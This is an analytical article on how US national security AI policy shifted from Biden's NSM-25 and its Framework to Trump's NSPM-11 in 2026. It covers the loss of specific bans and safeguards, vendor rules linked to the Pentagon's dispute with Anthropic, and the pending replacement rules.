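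The second case is a system that proposes military targets to an officer who accepts nearly all of them. No prohibition covers target selection itself. The clause on casualty estimates requires testing and trained oversight, but it applies only if the system also produces such estimates. Appendix I lists physical force, but the Framework's geographical limits on that list exclude strikes abroad on foreigners. The presumption for threat classification applies if the system labels individuals as terrorists, but not if it picks out buildings.

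That leaves the general definition, which fits well. When an officer accepts almost every proposal, it is hard to deny that the system's output is a principal basis for the strike. The agency would then have to counter automation bias and ensure "appropriate" human oversight, but the Framework set no minimum review time and no acceptance rate that should raise concern. A high rate could mean that the system is good or that the officer has stopped checking. An agency could find out which by inserting known errors into the proposals, but nothing required it to.

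The Pentagon might also have classed the system as part of a semi-autonomous weapon and applied Directive 3000.09, but the safeguards could have remained in force. John Turner, a Pentagon AI policy official, said in DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules* (2024) that approvals under the directive were "well positioned to incorporate" the minimum practices. He also confirmed that the Pentagon would revisit the directive to ensure it complied.

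The Framework did not ban the third case, an AI tool that advises on a nuclear launch, because the nuclear clause forbids removing the human, and a tool can advise without replacing anyone. But the clause also covers steps before the launch order, because it applies to actions critical to "informing" the president. A system that decided by itself whether a radar signal was an incoming missile and sent its conclusion straight to the president would break the rule, though probably not if an officer checked the conclusion first.

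The Framework does not specify how much the officer must do to count as being "in the loop", so someone who forwards the tool's assessment after a few seconds arguably qualifies. The tool would almost certainly be high-impact under the general definition, but a Chief AI Officer could waive the testing or training requirements for it. If White House staff ran the tool themselves, the rules might not apply at all, because they exclude the Executive Office of the President.

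### Criticism from both sides

Civil liberties groups objected above all that agencies would be judging themselves. An agency decided whether a use was high-impact, whether its benefits outweighed its risks and whether to waive a safeguard. Even the independent evaluator could be the Chief AI Officer, whose job included promoting AI. In the Framework's defence, outsiders cannot easily inspect secret programs, and civil liberties officers had to include each waiver and its justification in the annual reports that go to Congress under a 2007 law. Those reports provide a real check on agencies, but only if Congress takes an interest.

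The waiver grounds were broad, since someone running an urgent operation can see almost any delay as an unacceptable impediment. But Vought later kept the impediment ground for ordinary agencies, so it was not special treatment for the security services.

The objection to secrecy is stronger, because protecting sources and methods can justify hiding how a watchlisting system works but less clearly justifies hiding that an agency has one. Under M-24-10, ordinary agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, while security agencies had to publish only totals. Ordinary agencies also had to publish inventories of their AI and notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions. In a March 2025 letter, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) urged OMB to keep the inventory and notice requirements because they protected civil rights.

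The ban needs a word like "solely", because without one an agency could not investigate a violent suspect who also goes to demonstrations. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act uses the word in a similar way. But an agency can nearly always find a second reason to investigate someone. A test of whether protected activity was the *main* reason would have been harder to evade.

Trump's White House made the opposite criticism in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the replacement memorandum, which said that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption". The minimum practices did require paperwork, and an agency might have dropped a marginal project to avoid it. The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, was talking about OMB's rules for ordinary agencies when he blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in Biometric Update's *Trump administration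 announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. The procurement problems he mentioned are older than either document.

However, Turner told DefenseScoop that the memorandum had brought AI better resources and more attention from Pentagon leaders, though he had an interest in saying so. The Pentagon reported in its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) that it had no waivers of M-24-10's similar practices and did not then plan to issue any. This suggests that the practices were tolerable, or that few projects had yet run into them.

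The timing also weakens the White House's complaint. The minimum practices took effect three months into Trump's term, so his administration ran the waiver process for nearly all the time they were in force. Rules written under Biden cannot have been the only obstacle to using AI, because FedScoop still found "persistent barriers" when ordinary agencies filed compliance plans under Trump's lighter rules in autumn 2025.

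### What agencies did before June 2026

The departments' own guidance was due on 22 April 2025. Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed the intelligence agencies' guidance, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 January, three days before Trump took office. The directive set common risk rules for the intelligence agencies, with the Framework's restrictions and minimum practices as the baseline. It also required a register of AI models, inventories of restricted uses, and notice of each waiver to the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer within three days.

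The directive went further than the Framework in places. It required that recipients of intelligence data be told when AI had "substantially influenced" the data, not just when AI was the only source, unless security prevented this. It also called for extra guidance on using AI to analyse data about Americans, which would matter in the protest case.

Trump's officials kept the directive, with technical amendments to reflect his orders against diversity programmes and "gender ideology", and left in the passages on NSM-25 and the Framework. This is some evidence that the intelligence agencies still treated both as policy in force, but it is not conclusive, because the text also still mentions the revoked Executive Order 14110. The intelligence community's *SI Ethics* web page still lists the Framework, retitled with "SI" for "super intelligence", though the listing does not prove that anyone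 applies it.

In late 2024, the Department of Defense said in a statement that it was writing department-wide guidance on the minimum practices in both M-24-10 and NSM-25. By January 2026, its public emphasis had moved to speed. In a strategy, the Department of War (2026), as it was by then called, told each military department and combatant command to pick at least three projects to accelerate. The department's AI office would rank the projects "by speed and impact" and report progress monthly. The ranking does not repeal any safeguards, but it gives managers little reason to spend time on them.

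Public inventories are little help in checking compliance. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems and anything used within the intelligence community. An immigration tool at the Homeland Security Department therefore belongs in the inventory unless it is part of a national security system. A law exempts the Defense Department from the inventory, although the department said it was building an internal list.

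### The replacement of M-24-10

On 3 April 2025 OMB rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with Vought's memorandum, M-25-21. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented OMB's new policies as a way to remove burdensome reporting, while Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stressed how much stayed the same. Both descriptions are fair. Ordinary agencies still had to assess, test and monitor sensitive uses, which OMB now called "high-impact", as the Framework did. They no longer had to notify people harmed by AI-assisted decisions or let them opt out in favour of a human.

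M-25-21 did not directly change the rules for national security systems. It excluded them, as M-24-10 had, and OMB could not amend the Framework, which only a committee of senior National Security Council officials could update. A footnote in M-25-21 gave examples of other policies that governed these systems, including Directive 3000.09 and the intelligence agencies' ethics principles, but did not mention the Framework or NSM-25. Although the examples were not meant to be complete, the omission was odd because the Framework was the most detailed policy on the subject.

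The indirect effect was larger, because the Framework's high-impact list still referred to Appendix I of M-24-10, which OMB had rescinded. Elsewhere the Framework referred to M-24-10 "and its successor policies", but that entry did not. An agency could keep using the old appendix or switch to the list in M-25-21, which omits emotion detection and the protection of elections. The new list also covers only AI that is a principal basis for a decision, while the old one included AI that significantly influenced the outcome. A lawyer who wanted fewer systems to count as high-impact could now argue for the narrower list, even though nobody had amended the Framework.

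## What replaced the memorandum in June 2026

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, after which the Framework's broken reference to Appendix I no longer mattered. Most of NSPM-11's six pages concern getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence staff faster. Trump withdrew Biden's policy in one sentence, section 3(f), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". He did not list that guidance.

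### What "associated guidance" covers

The phrase almost certainly covers the Framework, whose scope section describes it as fulfilling the requirements of section 4.2 of NSM-25. The classified annex was part of NSM-25, so it lapsed too. Trump promised a new annex within 90 days.

It is less clear what happened to the rules agencies had written for themselves. In section 3(e) of NSPM-11, Trump told agency heads to update "all relevant policies and guidance" once the new rules were out. That instruction would make little sense if section 3(f) had already abolished them. On this reading, the intelligence agencies' directive, ICD 505, stays in force until the Director of National Intelligence changes it, although the Framework it uses as a baseline is gone.

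Section 3(e) is still the better guide because it deals with agency rules directly, but there is an argument for a broader reading. A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded NSM-8, Biden's memorandum on the cybersecurity of national security systems, and gave a committee 90 days to decide which related directives to keep. Trump's drafters therefore knew how to save subordinate rules, but they included no such step in NSPM-11.

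Some duties never depended on NSM-25. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress annually until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress also stated in that act that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models.

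None of these laws restores the Framework's nine bans or its minimum practices. Civil liberties officers must still report to Congress under the 2007 law, but the requirement to include every AI waiver in those reports came from the Framework.

### The four pillars and what changed

Trump organised the new policy around four "pillars". Under *adoption*, agencies are to look for missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Under *adaptation*, they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

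*Assurance* sets four technical standards. A system must be reliable (it performs as required under given conditions), robust (it keeps performing outside the conditions its designers intended), steerable (people can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives) and controllable (people can monitor and correct it). Under *accountability*, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use.

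| Subject | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine specific uses | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Safeguards | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | General standards and testing, with detailed rules to follow |
| Waivers | An agency could skip a safeguard for up to a year | An agency can keep a supplier it should have dropped for up to a year |
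| Public reporting | Yearly totals of waivers, and any unclassified additions to the lists | None specified |
| Vendors | Faster buying and easier entry for new companies | Rapid access to several vendors' models, plus two rules on vendors' conduct |
| Talent | Faster entry for foreign specialists, and a talent committee | Special hiring and pay, a reserve of outside experts, and a training curriculum |
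| Computing | Government facilities for frontier AI, shared computing for universities, and faster permits | A roadmap for high-security facilities, and an AI test range |
| Theft of models | Intelligence priorities, a list of weak points in the supply chain, and investment screening | Security partnerships with willing companies |
| International norms | One of three main objectives | No equivalent |

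The new bans are shorter and much vaguer. They bar "unlawful" surveillance, which was already illegal, and Trump did not define "ideological bias". For example, the Framework banned agencies from tracking people's phones only because they attended a protest. Under NSPM-11, an official who had bought the data legally could argue that this surveillance was neither unauthorized nor unlawful, and the dispute would then be about whether it violated the Privacy Act or the Constitution. The public text has no counterpart to the Framework's specific clauses on emotion detection, casualty estimates, immigration decisions and nuclear launch.

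An agency head can now use a waiver to let a company keep contracts it would otherwise lose, whereas waivers used to exempt systems from safeguards. The agency head has 30 days, rather than three, to tell the National Security Advisor and the science adviser.

Trump kept much of Biden's aim of protecting AI developers from theft, but made the help for companies more concrete. The government may now help them vet staff, secure data centres and resist "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Trump also dropped Biden's claim that bringing in skilled foreigners was a national security priority.

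The largest omission is diplomacy. Biden wrote that American success would depend partly on leadership in "developing effective global norms". Trump gave the State Department a narrower task, a strategy for sharing intelligence about foreign AI threats with allies. The list of recipients also narrowed. Biden addressed NSM-25 to 26 officials, including the ambassador to the United Nations and the heads of the foreign aid agency and the National Science Foundation. NSPM-11 went to 15 officials, and none of those three was among them.

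### The two rules for vendors

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

The word "capability" makes the rule demanding. A company that runs a model on its own servers is able to switch it off, even if it promises not to. Read literally, the rule would push agencies to run their own copies of models on computers they control. Even that might not be enough, because commercial cloud companies host some national security systems. Agencies will probably rely instead on contract clauses, which section 2(c) allows. The wording also leaves open whether a company "prevents use" by training a model to refuse certain tasks.

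Section 3(b) also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policies in section 2. The rule covers subcontractors too. An agency can terminate for default, on the grounds that the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault and normally means paying for work already done. An agency head can waive the rule for up to a year where national security requires the relationship, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats.

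Trump did not say how many incidents make a pattern, or give companies a way to contest the finding. He also did not explicitly forbid companies from negotiating limits on how the government uses their models, but Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the rule as aimed at companies that want such limits. An official could apply the rule to them by treating the limits as "unnecessary barriers" to adoption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed such limits more directly on 9 January 2026, when he gave an instruction to make vendors accept any lawful use, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

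Both rules respond to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said of the memo's origins, "There's no other interpretation." The waiver may also stem from the dispute, since the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model.

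The courts have split on the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, which is close to the reasoning behind the no-disable rule. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

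Shanahan thought the memorandum might give the administration a second chance to cancel Anthropic's contracts if it lost in court. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she saw it as preparation for the next dispute rather than a hedge against the lawsuits. She warned that the policy would have no effect unless it was written into individual contracts. Her warning matters more for most vendors, because a presidential memorandum does not by itself change a signed contract.

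### The rules due in September

Trump withdrew the Framework before asking for a successor, whereas the budget office had rescinded and replaced M-24-10 at the same time in April 2025. The budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for national security systems, had until 3 September 2026 to write a governance policy for AI in those systems. The revised weapons directive and the new classified annex were due the same day.

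In the interval, agencies still had their own policies, the statutes and the general duties in NSPM-11. But an official deciding on 6 June whether an AI system needed an independent evaluation no longer had a presidential list of minimum practices to consult.

By early December the administration did not appear to have published the governance policy, though it could have circulated one privately, and the annex would be secret in any case. The committee also had other work over the summer. In NSPM-12, Trump re-established it with members representing the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the budget office and the NSA, and gave it 90 days to review all its existing policies. It deals mainly with cybersecurity, and none of its four members is a civil liberties official.

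Trump's instruction to make the policy consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate" is the best clue to its content. M-25-21 kept similar safeguards for ordinary agencies. If the committee follows it closely, the policy could restore a good part of the safeguards lost in June, but the instruction leaves the committee free to depart from it.

The other September rule was an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The existing version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and rigorous hardware and software checks. It does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

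The argument over the revision centres on that exclusion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would help with software that proposes targets, which did not fit clearly under either the Framework or the directive. Others, including Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favour the smaller change of updating the existing definitions.

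Shanahan thought the 90-day deadline was feasible for modest changes but too short to do a sweeping overhaul properly. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement.

No revised directive appeared to be public by early December either. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators may know more than the public. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has pressed ahead with the weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander for a new drone and robotics headquarters by 7 January 2027.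 The command is supposed to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

By 3 October, agencies also had to revise their buying procedures, begin exchanging data and models, start a training curriculum and form the partnerships with companies. Much of this is internal work that officials could have finished without announcing it. The Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to give the White House a joint strategy on AI risk by the same date.

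### The case for replacing NSM-25, and the objections

The White House said in its fact sheet that it replaced NSM-25 mainly because the memorandum had imposed "ideological mandates" and fostered dangerous dependence on single vendors.

The fact sheet gives no examples of the mandates. Biden wanted faster permitting for data centres to be consistent with the country's climate goals, and he wanted voluntary model tests to cover discrimination and bias where appropriate. An opponent could fairly call those political choices. But the Framework's ban on disadvantaging people because of race, sex or religion covered only unlawful disadvantage, so it is hard to see what an agency could gain from removing it.

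The charge about vendors has less support in the text of NSM-25. Section 3.1 made competition in American AI development a policy goal. Subsection 4.1 set up a working group to simplify and speed up government buying so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. The dependence was real, since Claude was the first commercial language model authorized for classified networks. But in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The same fact sheet praises those agreements.

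In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, two former officials gave the new memorandum a mixed review. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz agree that it contains serious commitments to testing and accountability. Nguyen sees it as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on technology it cannot build itself. He argues that the no-disable rule settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to set those limits.

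Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, finds "more continuity than change", but doubts whether this White House will respect the checks that its accountability language depends on. He is right about the broad aims, since both presidents wanted fast adoption, testing and responsible commanders. There is much less continuity in the specific bans and minimum practices, and that won't change unless the governance policy restores them.

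EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that Trump had asked agencies to respect civil liberties without telling them how. It also objected to the memorandum's phrase "privacy and civil liberties of American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot take those protections away, and another sentence in it refers to the Constitution's protections more generally. But the narrower phrase could still mislead an analyst into thinking that only citizens' data needs care.

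Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the memorandum. Its president, Brad Carson, praised the attention to technical talent, secure computing, testing and autonomous weapons in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement published by Rocco. These are reasons to think the government will use AI more competently, but Carson did not address the loss of the Framework's bans.

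In *Arms Control Today*, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described a turn towards caution. It pointed to the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful surveillance, and contrasted them with Trump's hands-off approach in 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the opposite shift, from putting governance first to putting speed first. The two articles use different baselines. NSPM-11 is more cautious than Trump's early AI orders but less restrictive than the memorandum it replaced.

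Congress may settle some of this itself. The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI for the annual defence bill. The House committee's version would have the Pentagon update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the choices to the department.
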